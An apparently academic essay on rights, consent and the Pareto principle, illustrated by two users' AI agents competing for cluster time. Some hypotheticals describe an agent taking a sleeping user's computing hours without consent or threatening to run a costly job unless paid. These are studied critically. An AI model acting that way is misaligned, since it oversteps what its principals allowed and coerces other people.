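Under Ben's right, "nobody" ranks above "Ben's agent". Under Ana's, "Ana's agent" ranks above "nobody". Both of them are better off if Ben's agent uses the processor than if Ana's does, so the rankings form a cycle in which every option ranks below another. Ben's worry about heat doesn't come from a lack of respect for Ana, so more respect would not remove it.

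An early criticism of Sen's theorem was that it attributed to liberals a stronger claim than they made. The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted his proof, but thought there was no general presumption in favour of individual choice when that choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that this version of liberalism demands nothing beyond the Pareto principle, and called it an "empty box". It would protect a person's freedom to read a book or express an opinion only as long as nobody objected. It would protect even less on a shared cluster, because nearly every job there slows somebody else's.

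A different conception of freedom doesn't avoid the conflict either. Philip Pettit defends *republican freedom*, the view that a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this conception is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism, and so is vulnerable to a version of the same theorem.

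### Rights that remove options

Nozick disagreed with Sen's use of rights to help rank the options. He thought rights work as side constraints, so each person fixes the matters that are his to decide, and a group ranking applies only to whatever remains.

In the processor example, Ben rules out his agent using the processor, and Ana rules out leaving it idle by deciding that her agent will use it. The only option left is for Ana's agent to use it, so there is no cycle. But that option is the worst in total, and both Ana and Ben would have preferred that Ben's agent use the processor. The ranking still satisfies the Pareto principle among the remaining options, because the option they both preferred has already been removed. Nozick's view therefore makes rights consistent with one another but not with the Pareto principle.

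He can reply that Ana and Ben are free to make a deal. Ben's agent could offer to test the processor if Ana's agent keeps off it. Ana would then gain 20 and Ben 30 compared with having no deal. This is a good reply when they can negotiate and rely on each other's promises. But if Ana's agent gives up its turn before Ben's has started, Ben will be tempted to leave the processor idle. Somebody may then have to make Ben's agent run the test he no longer wants, just as somebody would have to make sure that Prude read the book.

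### Rights that people can waive

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a version of rights that satisfies the Pareto principle. Roughly, a person's right to decide between two options lapses if exercising it would lead, through the rights of others or through unanimous preference, to an outcome he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid.

If Ben insists on leaving the processor idle, Ana's right leads to her agent using it. That leaves him 40 worse off, compared with 10 if his own agent used it, so his right lapses. Ana keeps her right because if she insists on her agent using the processor, their shared preference for Ben's agent over hers moves the choice to Ben's agent, which she likes even more. The ranking is now Ben's agent > Ana's agent > nobody, with no cycle. Gibbard proved that rights which can lapse in this way are compatible with the Pareto principle whatever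 people prefer.

The drawback is that Ben may never have waived his claim, because preferring a result is different from choosing to waive a claim. If the scheduler works out that Ben ought to give way and runs his job on the processor, it has made his decision for him, and it may be wrong about what he would prefer. If the scheduler waits for Ben to agree, he keeps his power to decide, but the result again depends on whether he and Ana can agree.

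Waivable rights also make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Ben has a reason to use the processor only because Ana otherwise would, so he would leave it idle if her agent had no access. The law professor Howard Chang defends this feature in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), using the book in Sen's example. Prude's willingness to read the book may depend on whether Lewd can credibly threaten to read it. The threat may still be credible if Lewd doesn't know the book's language but could learn it.

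### Rights as moves in a game

Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, criticised minimal liberalism in a different way. They argued that a right gives its holder a set of actions she may choose from, but doesn't guarantee that the group's ranking will match her preference. The outcome depends on what everyone chooses. A *game form* lists each person's permitted actions and the outcome of every combination of actions, so we can write one down without knowing anyone's preferences.

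The order in which people choose is part of the game form. Suppose the scheduler offers the processor to Ana's agent first, and to Ben's only if hers declines. Ana can predict that Ben would leave it idle, since he prefers 0 to −10. So her agent accepts, and she gets 10 instead of 0. If the scheduler asks Ben's agent first, Ben can predict that Ana will accept if he declines, which would leave him with −40. So his agent accepts, and he gets −10.

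In the second order, Ben ends up using the processor even though he would rather nobody used it. Under Sen's condition of minimal liberalism, this counts as a failure to respect his right. But Ben was free to decline, and he accepted because of what Ana would do next. The game-form view therefore seems to describe his right better.

However, it doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. When Ana chose first, both exercised the same rights and got an outcome that was worse for both than Ben's agent using the processor. In some cases, no order of choosing avoids such an outcome. Suppose each agent may run at full speed during its own hours, which makes its principal 10 better off but the other principal 30 worse off by slowing her work. Full speed is better for each principal whatever the other agent does, so both agents choose it, and each principal ends up 20 worse off than if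 neither had. Whether rights lead to such results now depends on the design of the game and on people's preferences.

| Treatment of rights | Who uses the processor | Would both prefer another option? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's constraints, without a deal | Ana's agent | Yes |
| Nozick's constraints, with an enforceable deal | Ben's agent | No |
| Gibbard's waivable rights | Ben's agent | No |
| Game in which Ana chooses first | Ana's agent | Yes |
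| Game in which Ben chooses first | Ben's agent | No |

Only Gibbard's proposal removes the conflict for all preferences. Under Nozick's, the conflict reappears when rights have removed an option that everyone prefers, and under the game-form view, it reappears when people's choices lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

### Giving weight to something besides welfare

Perhaps a rule could treat infringements as bad without giving anyone a veto, if the operator added up everyone's welfare and subtracted something for each infringement. This is less strict than a guaranteed domain, but it can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that this is true of every method that gives weight to anything besides welfare.

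A method is *welfarist* if its ranking of outcomes depends only on how well off each person is in them. Suppose the operator subtracts 5 for an infringement, and Ana's agent might come to use Ben's idle hours in three ways.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lends the hours | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ana's agent takes the hours | 100 | 0 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Ana's agent takes the hours, and each user gets extra computing time worth 1 | 101 | 1 | 102 − 5 = 97 |

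The operator scores the first outcome above the third, although Ana and Ben are both better off in the third. (If Ben is upset or inconvenienced by the taking, that already counts towards his welfare. The 5 is for the infringement itself.)

Kaplow and Shavell's argument has the same steps:

1. If a method isn't welfarist, it will score two outcomes differently even though everyone is equally well off in both.
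2. We can improve the lower-scoring outcome by giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want.
3. If the score changes *continuously* with the amount of that good, a small enough gift raises it by less than the original gap.
4. The method still favours the first outcome, although everyone prefers the improved one.

In the example, any gift worth less than 2.5 to each of them works. Continuity matters in the third step because without it the score could jump as soon as the gift is more than zero.

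Chang points out that a method can allow that jump. Suppose the operator ranks outcomes by total welfare and uses infringements only to break ties. Lending then beats taking when the totals are equal, but taking with any gift, however small, beats lending. The method isn't welfarist, and it never prefers an outcome that is worse for everyone. But it hardly protects Ben. In case 2, taking his hours raises the total by 70, so there is no tie and his right makes no difference.

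Chang also presents theories that protect Ben much more. They start from the outcome to which people are entitled and allow a different one only if everyone prefers it, however much another outcome would increase total welfare. If Ben is entitled to his ten hours, Ana's agent may not take two of them in case 2, because Ben would lose 30, but it may buy them for 40 in case 4.

Kaplow and Shavell object that, under these theories, a tiny saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone gains from the saving, and they would then all agree to waive their rights. This is a reasonable answer if they do agree. But suppose Ben is asleep, and Ana's agent takes the two hours and leaves him 40. The ranking favours the taking because both are better off than if the agent had left the hours alone. Like Gibbard's proposal, it substitutes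 unanimous preference for consent, which Ben hasn't given.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider it absurd for the ranking of two outcomes to depend on whether a third is possible. But the processor case is an ordinary example of this. Ben's willingness to use the processor depends on what Ana will do if he declines, so a method that ignored her alternative would misrepresent his reasons.

Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the continuity assumption is problematic and proves a version of the theorem from a weaker assumption, which prevents small errors from being magnified. That makes the tiebreaker less attractive, because any non-welfarist method that satisfies the Pareto principle must fail Woo's condition. This matters somewhat in practice, because if an agent estimates that Ben gains 1 from a taking when he really loses 1, a method that lets unanimous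 preference override his right will give the opposite answer to the one it would give with the correct estimate.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang raised another challenge in 2003. They accepted that the theorem is valid but denied that it applies to every non-welfarist principle, because a method may use information other than welfare to decide how welfare counts in different societies. For example, an operator might give more weight to the welfare of users who paid for the machines. On any one cluster, where the payments are fixed, the ranking would depend only on welfare and would satisfy the Pareto principle. But the weights could differ between two clusters because different people had paid.

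Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept this in their reply but say it is irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime wants courts to care about that within a single society, even when two legal systems leave everyone equally well off. Someone who thinks an agent should ask first likewise wants asking to matter within a single society, even when it doesn't change anyone's welfare. Weights based on payment might give Ben more hours, but they wouldn't give him a say over them.

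The theorem is a serious problem for an operator who puts a fixed penalty on infringements, but less of one for Nozick, who doesn't score outcomes. He can admit that one outcome is better for everyone and still deny that Ana's agent may bring it about without consent. That avoids the contradiction, but Ana and Ben still both lose out when Ben is asleep and can't accept an offer he would like.

### Non-interference as a principle about welfare

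The theorems so far require particular choices or weights. *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) studies a more general principle inspired by Mill, called "Non-Interference", but it concerns changes in a person's welfare, not the use of things in her domain. *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2017) describes the principle as requiring that society not penalize people after changes in their situation that don't affect others.

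Suppose the operator has two plans for the cluster and prefers plan A. Then Ben becomes worse off under both plans, or better off under both, while Ana's position under each stays the same. Ben still does better under plan A than under plan B. The operator should not switch to plan B, because that would penalize Ben for a change that affected only him.

The table shows how two familiar rules apply here. One is to choose the plan with the larger total, and the other is to choose the plan under which the worse-off user does better.

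| Situation | Plan A | Plan B | Larger total | Better for the worse-off user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Ana 20, Ben 50 | Ana 50, Ben 10 | A, 70 to 60 | A, 20 to 10 |
| After a loss to Ben | Ana 20, Ben 15 | Ana 50, Ben 5 | B, 55 to 35 | A, 15 to 5 |
| After a gain to Ben instead | Ana 20, Ben 80 | Ana 50, Ben 60 | B, 110 to 100 | B, 50 to 20 |

If the operator maximizes total welfare, Ben's loss also deprives him of the plan he prefers. Favouring the worse-off user avoids this, but the operator then abandons plan A after Ben gains.

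Mariotti and Veneziani prove that such failures are unavoidable when the principle covers changes of every kind. A ranking by welfare that satisfies both the full principle and unanimity must be *dictatorial*, meaning it follows one person's preferences whenever she has any. The 2017 article extends the result to social decision rules generally. A dictatorship satisfies both conditions. If the operator always chooses the plan Ana prefers, nothing that happens only to Ben can change the choice, and any plan that everyone prefers is one she prefers.

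Few people would accept that as a way of respecting Ben. The 2013 article also finds that restricted versions of the principle are compatible with standard rankings, so the practical lesson is to adopt a weaker requirement. For example, one could forbid the operator to penalize people after losses but allow it after gains. The rule that favours the worst-off user always meets that requirement. If Ben loses under both plans but still does better under A, and A's worst-off user is now worse off than B's, that user can't be Ben, because he is even worse off under B. It must be someone else, whose position hasn't changed, so the rule would already have preferred B.

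These theorems leave open whether Ben may have a domain. Someone who believes in guaranteed domains can say that Ben's hours are his regardless of how the operator ranks the plans. The theorems are more troubling for someone who hopes to do without domains and account for respect for individuals only by adjusting a ranking of everyone's welfare.

### Sen's theorem and the training of AI models

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people disagree, developers need a rule for combining their judgements. Mishra argues that no democratic rule can let more than one person decide the matters that should be private to them. He concludes that developers should disclose the voting rules they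 use and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model aligned with everybody.

Mishra's illustration doesn't produce the conflict. Two people judge three outputs, which say that a political party is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is too complicated to fit either description (3). The first person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer 3 to 1, and Mishra lets the second person decide that 2 is better than 3. The resulting ranking, 2, 3, 1, is consistent and satisfies the Pareto principle. Suppose instead that the first person controls the choice between 1 and 3, and the second controls the choice between 2 and 3. A cycle then arises only if the second person ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. But that person would want the model to call the party fascist, the opposite of the view Mishra describes.

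This mistake affects only the example, and Sen's theorem still applies to any rule that meets its conditions. But Mishra sometimes claims more than the theorem proves. He writes, for example, that alignment with everyone will "always" violate some user's private preferences. Sen shows that for each rule, *some* combination of preferences creates a conflict, though other combinations may not.

A model's statement about a political party also probably doesn't belong to any one user's domain. Mishra's example of a student who doesn't want to encounter language she considers racist is better. If the model can speak differently to her and to her classmates, the class doesn't need a single ranking of outputs. Mishra's proposal for narrower models could also reduce the need for a single ranking.

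In Mishra's setting, people rank a model's outputs during training and cannot bargain by giving up one protected choice in return for another. Agents that act for different principals can make such trades. For example, Ben's agent can offer to test the processor if Ana's agent stays off it. Mishra's result therefore gives no reason to think the two agents must end up with an outcome that both would reject. The result applies more directly to what a developer trains one shared model to prefer before any such negotiation begins.

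Bargaining has limits too, because agents can use their rights to make threats. Suppose Ana would learn nothing from running a job on the processor and would lose 5 by doing so. Her agent could threaten to run one unless Ben paid her 20, and he would be better off paying than losing 40. If a person made the threat, Ben might refuse to pay, expecting her not to carry it out at a loss to herself. Refusing is harder if the threat comes from an agent whose program he can inspect and he sees that it will run the job automatically. Giving Ben a claim against the heat would remove the threat, but then Ana would need his consent for every heavy job.

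## Using another's resources without asking

If Ana needs Ben's consent for every heavy job, some jobs will have to wait until he wakes up. The delay is usually only inconvenient, but sometimes it does far more damage than the job would. Many people who believe in guaranteed domains therefore let others enter one without consent if they have a good enough reason. On this middle view, the hours are still Ben's, and anyone who takes them owes him something even if she was right to take them. Its defenders have to explain how good the reason must be, and why someone who can compensate the owner may not simply take whatever she likes.

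### Infringing and violating a right

In a 1978 article, Joel Feinberg imagines a hiker caught in a blizzard. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is plainly justified but owes the owner for what she used.

These judgements fit together if the owner's right stays in force during the storm. The hiker then infringes it without violating it. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, defends this description against the view that rights are absolute and every infringement is therefore a violation. She argues that people have duties to a right-holder even when they may act against his right. They should first ask him to release them from their duty, if there is time, and compensate him for any loss if they can't get a release.

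Someone who thinks rights are absolute can instead build exceptions into them, so that the owner only has a right that people keep out of his cabin in ordinary weather. The hiker then infringes no right, but it becomes harder to explain why she should pay the owner, or why she should have phoned him first if she could. On Thomson's account, both duties come from the owner's right to his cabin.

### How large the gain must be

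Thomson begins with what she calls the Tradeoff Idea, that infringing a claim is permissible if and only if it would be sufficiently better for the people it helps than respecting the claim would be for the claim holder. She sets no single threshold for "sufficiently" because claims differ in *stringency*. The worse an infringement would make things for the claim holder, the more stringent his claim and the larger the gain needed to justify infringing it.

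For example, she thinks that you may kick a man in the shin to save four lives if the kick will only bruise him, but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man to save five patients, even though this also saves four lives on balance. If the first man had a disease that made any kick fatal, his claim not to be kicked would be as stringent as his claim not to be killed.

Taken literally, this gives Ben very little protection in case 1. The taking leaves him no worse off, so his claim is hardly stringent, and if Ana's agent couldn't reach him, almost any gain to her would be enough to justify it. Ripstein would object that the wrong lies in using what is someone else's to decide about, not in leaving them worse off. In case 2, Ana gains a little more than three times what Ben loses, and we can't tell from Thomson's account whether that is enough.

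Another of Thomson's conditions is that an agent may not infringe a claim, however weak, if the agent can produce a comparable gain without infringing any claim. This rules out taking the hours in case 4, because Ana's agent can buy them. Thomson notes that buying a release changes who gets the gain, but she doesn't think this excuses the agent from buying one.

Another condition, which Thomson calls the High-Threshold Thesis, is that at least one person's gain must be large enough by itself to justify the infringement. Suppose an agent could use Ben's two hours for a clean-up that gave 500 other users a benefit of 2 each. The total gain of 1,000 is more than twenty times Ben's loss of 30, so the clean-up would be permissible on Sobel's value-sensitive view. Thomson's thesis forbids it, because no single user's benefit of 2 justifies imposing a loss of 30 on Ben.

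She admits that the thesis is very strong, since it also forbids killing one person to save billions. She doesn't rely on it in her later arguments. But she thinks anyone who rejects it needs some other limit, because it would surely be wrong to kill one person to spare billions a minor headache.

Agents usually have to act before they know the result. Thomson is inclined to weight a benefit by how much the act raises its probability. If finishing the job is worth 100 to Ana, and the extra hours would raise the chance that it finishes from zero to 80 per cent, they give her an advantage of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Taking them could then be permissible even if the job later crashed. Thomson admits she knows of no good argument for this view, but finds it the natural one.

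### Two boats and two docks

American courts have dealt with cases like the hiker's. Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and children when a violent storm forced him to tie up at a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court held that if Ploof's allegations were true, necessity justified his use of the dock and he could sue the dock owner for what the servant did.

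Necessity therefore excused Ploof and also took away the dock owner's ordinary liberty to remove a boat tied up without permission. In a similar example from Thomson, a man wants to cross private land because his sick child will die otherwise. She thinks the landowner ought not to stop him, even though crossing would infringe the landowner's claim that he keep off.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they failed, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but a majority held that the shipowner must pay because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it damaged the dock. The court thought the shipowner would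 have owed nothing if the storm had driven a disabled ship against the dock.

That combination fits Thomson's account well. The shipowner infringed the dock owner's right for a sufficient reason, so it did nothing wrong but still had to make up the loss.

However, an advocate of net welfare can explain the payment without assuming that the dock owner's right survives the emergency. Fennell describes a "single owner" test, which favours rules that lead separate parties to act as one owner of all their property would. Someone who owned both the ship and the dock would have kept the ship tied up if she expected that to save her more than 500 dollars. A shipowner that has to pay for damage to the dock has a reason to make the same choice.

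This explanation works less well for the hiker, who would break into the cabin however much she had to pay. A duty to pay might still do some good, since owners who expected to lose their furniture without compensation might stop stocking their cabins. The accounts disagree more clearly if nobody will ever find out who burned the furniture and her payment wouldn't affect anyone's behaviour. On Thomson's account she still owes the owner, whereas on the net-welfare account she should pay only if the money would do him more good than it would do her. Most people would probably say that she owes him the money, but *Vincent* is compatible with both explanations.

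### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Even if compensation is enough to justify taking something in an emergency, it may not be enough in other cases. Nozick accepted it as enough for some activities, such as pollution, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he gave two main reasons against generally letting people take things as long as they pay for them.

His first reason is that if people were allowed to break your arm as long as they compensated you fully, you would probably still be afraid of it. Someone who breaks an arm can compensate her victim, but she doesn't compensate everyone else who worried about being next. It would also be unfair to charge her alone for their worry, because it comes from the general permission and not from her act. This reason is weaker for computing time, since few people would worry much about losing it, though users who might lose hours without warning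 may still hoard them.

Nozick's other reason concerns how the gains from exchange are divided. If Ana compensates Ben only for his loss, she keeps all the benefit of the transfer. If she had to ask him first, he could bargain for some of it.

| How Ana's agent gets the two hours | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes them and pays nothing | +100 | −30 | +70 |
| Takes them and pays 30 | +70 | 0 | +70 |
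| Asks and pays 40 | +60 | +10 | +70 |

Asking costs Ana 10 more than paying Ben 30 afterwards. So if the rule lets her agent choose, the agent will never ask, and Ben will always get the lowest price he could have accepted. An advocate of net welfare may not object, since the total is 70 in every row. But anyone who thinks the hours are Ben's has reason to question why Ana can make him sell them at that price.

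A rule could require a larger payment, such as 65, which would leave Ana and Ben each with a gain of 35. That would answer Nozick's complaint about who gains, but someone would have to estimate Ana's benefit as well as Ben's loss, and both would have a reason to misreport. Ben would also still be unable to refuse.

Nozick didn't think these reasons ruled out every compensated crossing. He was more willing to allow an act with compensation when people don't fear it and negotiating beforehand would be impossible or very expensive.

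### Who sets the price

Lawyers and economists have further developed the point about the expense of negotiating. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish the two rules by who decides what a thing is worth. The owner decides under a property rule, while a court or other public body decides under a liability rule, even if the owner would have asked for more.

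They also describe *inalienable* entitlements, which the owner may not sell even if he wants to. Different rules can protect the same thing against different people or in different circumstances. For example, a neighbour can buy a house only if the owner agrees, but the government can take it for a public purpose if it pays, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale the owner makes while drunk.

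The main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can cost so much that a beneficial transfer never happens. Calabresi and Melamed imagine Guidacres, a tract of land divided into 1,000 parcels, each with a different owner who values it at 8,000 dollars. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay 100 dollars to turn the land into a park. The park is worth 10 million dollars to the town and would cost the owners 8 million, which leaves a gain of 2 million to share.

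Many of the owners may demand more than 10,000 dollars because they can guess that there is money to spare. This is the *hold-out* problem. If the average demand exceeds 10,000, the town can't afford the park. Even if the owners agree to sell for 8 million, some citizens may claim that they don't care about parks, hoping that others will pay. If too many do this, the town won't raise the money.

A liability rule avoids both problems. The town can pay each owner a price set by a public body and tax the citizens for the benefit. Calabresi and Melamed add that a liability rule may be better even when bargaining could succeed. Suppose it would cost 1.5 million dollars to exclude citizens who hadn't paid and to persuade the owners to reveal what their land was worth to them. The sale would still be worthwhile at a total of 9.5 million dollars, including 8 million for the land, but the bargaining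 would waste money if a public body could value everything for less than 1.5 million.

Accidents are a more extreme example. If everyone had a property right not to suffer accidental injury, a driver would have to find all the people she might hit and buy their permission in advance, so few people would drive.

The drawback of liability rules is that the public body may set the wrong price. An owner who says his parcel is worth 12,000 dollars to him may be holding out for more money, or he may be attached to the place where he grew up, and the price of the parcel next door can't show which. If the cluster's operator sets Ben's compensation at 30 when the two hours are worth 50 to him, Ben loses 20 and can't prevent it. The case for a liability rule therefore depends on whether wrong prices cause smaller losses than failed bargains.

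### If asking costs almost nothing

AI agents may change that comparison. Suppose Ana and Ben had to negotiate over the two hours in person, and each spent time worth 40 doing so. They would be better off not starting, because the negotiation would cost 80 and they could gain only 70. A liability rule would be useful in that case if the operator could value the hours cheaply. But if Ana's and Ben's agents could negotiate for a total cost of 0.1, Ana and Ben would keep 69.9 of the gain, and nobody else would have to guess what Ben's hours were worth.

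Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, expect agents to make deals like this. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, gives the example of two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, and later uses the money to persuade other agents to give way on something its user cares about more. In another example, one robot pays another to carry out a nearby task, compensating it for the time, the energy and the change to its schedule.

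If asking is easy, the economics of liability rules would support something closer to property rules, which require the owner's consent, for ordinary transfers between two parties. This helps the guaranteed-domain account only by removing one of the drawbacks of following it. An advocate of net welfare can accept the same rule as long as asking stays easy.

Asking will still fail sometimes. Suppose a disk is failing, and Ana's agent has two seconds to copy her data to the only free space, which is Ben's. If Ben's agent needs five seconds to answer, Ana's agent is in much the same position as Ploof. It may have a sufficient reason to use the space, provided that it tells Ben afterwards and pays for any loss. It shouldn't get the same allowance if it noticed the fault an hour earlier and put off asking. Thomson makes the related point that we are at fault for failing to respect a claim if it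 was our own fault that we couldn't respect it.

AI agents can exchange a thousand offers in the time people would take to exchange one, but each agent still gains by overstating what its user's resources are worth. Suppose a job needs one minute from each of ten users at the same moment. Each minute is worth 5 to its user and the job is worth 100, so running it would create a gain of 100 − 50 = 50 for the users and the job's owner to share. But if every user's agent demands 15, the total price is 150 and the job won't run.

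Holdouts are a more serious problem when the owner can't be replaced. If Ana needs two hours on a large cluster and any user's hours will do, Ben can't hold out for 90 when another user would accept 35. But if Ben's agent has locked a file that Ana's job has to change, she can't get access from anyone else. Computing time, like bread and unlike the last parcel in Guidacres, is usually available from many owners, so a property rule seems safer for hours than for file locks.

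With many owners, requests can also become a burden. Even a request that Ana's agent can send effortlessly takes up some of Ben's agent's time, and some of Ben's own if he wants to decide for himself. The operator could avoid this by letting Ben publish a price, so that agents only have to ask if they want a different one. Ben would still control the decision without spending much time on it.

Easy bargaining may also favour people who have better agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they worry that very many rapid negotiations could widen the gap. If Ben's agent is much weaker than Ana's, it may always settle for 31. That is more than the 30 he would get under a liability rule, but it gives him very little of the gain that Nozick thought consent would let him share.

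### What counts as consent between agents

Being able to ask easily is useful only if the answer counts as consent. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, considers an agent that wants to share a photograph that shows its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's permission isn't enough, because sharing the photograph also affects her friends. Singh holds that, ideally, anyone an action affects or may affect adversely should consent to it.

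Singh's principle is too demanding as a general rule. Ana would need Ben's consent to buy the last hours in case 3, and every agent on a busy network would need consent to send a message. The principle is more plausible if it covers only effects on things the other person is entitled to decide about, but then we first need an account of what those things are.

Singh also discusses whether consent is a mental act, in which Ben decides to let Ana use the hours, or a communication that gives her a liberty she lacked. It is hard to see how a mental act alone changes what Ana may do before anyone tells her, but if consent is only a communication, it is hard to explain why a "yes" sent by mistake shouldn't count. Singh reports that the legal philosopher Larry Alexander distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability. Ana acts wrongly if she causes harm without Ben's real consent where she needed it,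 but she is culpable only if she didn't believe she had it.

Singh tries to combine both views in a list of criteria for valid consent. The table pairs these criteria with examples, taken from the cluster, of how a "yes" could fail to meet them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a "yes" from Ben or his agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent | Ana's agent infers it from Ben's light use of the cluster |
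| Free will | Nobody coerces the person consenting | Ana's agent threatens to slow Ben's other jobs |
| Truth | The person's relevant beliefs are true and complete | Ben's agent thinks his job needs eight hours, but it needs ten |
| Capacity, cognition and attention | The person is fit to decide, intends to consent and is thinking about it | Ben approves his fiftieth request of the day without reading it |
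| Statutes | The consent meets the rules that apply | The operator doesn't allow users to lend hours |
| Power | The person asking doesn't dominate the person consenting | Ana is Ben's manager |
| Honesty | The person asking doesn't mislead | Ana's agent promises to return the hours but has no plan to |

Most consent on computers today meets few of these criteria. Singh traces this practice to a doctrine from the 1960s called *notice and choice*, under which a company tells people how it will use their information and asks them to agree. People accept terms they can't understand or negotiate. A cluster could get consent in the same way, by making every user click to agree that others may take her hours. That would eliminate requests, but the clicks would be very weak evidence that users had chosen to give up control.

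Singh leaves several problems open, including how to verify that an agent gives consent only where it should and respects a refusal. An agent also has to learn its user's wishes without asking tedious questions. These problems matter more as asking for consent gets faster, because Ben's agent could agree to a hundred loans before Ben noticed that it had misunderstood him.

### Imagining what the owner would say

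When Ben can't answer, Ana's agent could try to work out what he would have said. People seem to reason like this about one another's property. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that we sometimes decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining a negotiation between the people it affects. They call this *virtual bargaining*.

In their first study, a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The researchers recruited 360 people online and divided them into six groups of 60. In five groups, the offer was $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. In the sixth, the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Each person said whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to do each of ten acts, which ranged from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house.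 Another 100 people said how much the stranger would have to offer Hank for permission to do the same things to Hank's own property.

People tended to find an act more acceptable when the offer was larger and less acceptable when owners would demand more compensation. In a regression on the logarithms of both amounts, the coefficient was 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation (both p < 0.0001). Neither amount should have mattered if people had applied a strict rule against touching a neighbour's property, and the offer shouldn't have mattered if they had cared only about how badly Hank broke the rule.

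This result counts against those two explanations, but it doesn't show that people imagined a bargain. Someone who simply added up gains and losses would also approve of large offers and disapprove of serious damage. So would someone who thought Hank should follow his own preferences, including his concern for his neighbour.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour. If people imagine a bargain, many should choose either half the money or the cost of the damage, because both are natural points of agreement. Someone who wanted to maximize total welfare might have no view about the payment. If she considered that money is worth less to people who have more of it, she would favour an equal split. But she should then also tell Hank to share a gift that had nothing to do with his neighbour. Levine and colleagues conclude from their experiments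 as a whole that purely rule-based and outcome-based theories can't explain the judgements.

This evidence comes from a group of online participants judging invented cases, so it doesn't show that their judgements are correct. It does suggest that people seem to consider whether the owner would have accepted the deal, rather than treating ownership as an absolute barrier or as just another factor to weigh.

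Owners in the data demanded widely different amounts for the same damage, and Ana's agent would face the same difficulty. To predict the judgements, the researchers used a figure high enough to satisfy about nine owners in ten, although they report that other choices gave similar results. Suppose nine users in ten would lend two hours for 40, and Ana's agent takes two hours from each of 100 sleeping users, leaving each of them 40. About ten will wake up to find that it has taken their hours at a price they would have refused.

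Even the other ninety haven't consented. An imagined "yes" fails Singh's first criterion because nobody has communicated anything, and on Hart's view of rights, the owners haven't used their control. Virtual bargaining therefore works better as a test of when an infringement is justified than as a substitute for consent. Using it this way fits the rest of Thomson's account, since Ana's agent should still ask if it can and pay if it can't ask.

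### Virtual bargaining as a rule for AI

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the same researchers, propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems reason in a similar way. They start from *contractualism*, the family of moral theories that base right conduct on what the people affected would agree to. They argue that reaching agreement at scale still takes a lot of time and resources, even for advanced AI. This is compatible with *Virtual Agent Economies*, which shares two of the paper's authors but sounds more hopeful, because two agents may quickly agree on a price for two hours even if a whole society can't quickly agree on how to divide scarce medical care.

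They propose matching the method to the decision. An agent might arrange a real negotiation for a new problem that affects many people. When that would take too much time or effort, it could simulate the negotiation, or ask what would happen if everyone followed the same policy. For routine matters, it could apply a stored rule, such as "do not use another user's hours without asking".

The paper suggests one way to make this precise, using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, the agent multiplies together everybody's gains compared with having no agreement, and the best agreement has the largest product. If Ana pays a price p for the two hours in case 4, she gains 100 − p and Ben gains p − 30, so the product is

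(100 − p) × (p − 30).

At a price of 30, the product is 70 × 0 = 0. At 40 it is 60 × 10 = 600, and its maximum, 35 × 35 = 1,225, is at 65. The product is therefore zero when compensation only covers Ben's loss, which is the result Nozick would want. In case 1, where Ben loses nothing by giving up the hours, the best price is 50. He gets half the gain because the hours are his, although he had no use for them.

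The agent then chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. This formula is flawed because it subtracts an ordinary cost from a product of two gains, so the answer depends on the units. Suppose a stored rule would cost nothing to use and set the price at 40, while bargaining would cost 500 and reach 65. Under the formula, the agent should choose bargaining, because 1,225 − 500 = 725, which is more than the stored rule's 600. But Ana and Ben gain only 70 between them, so it would be absurd to spend 500 on dividing it.

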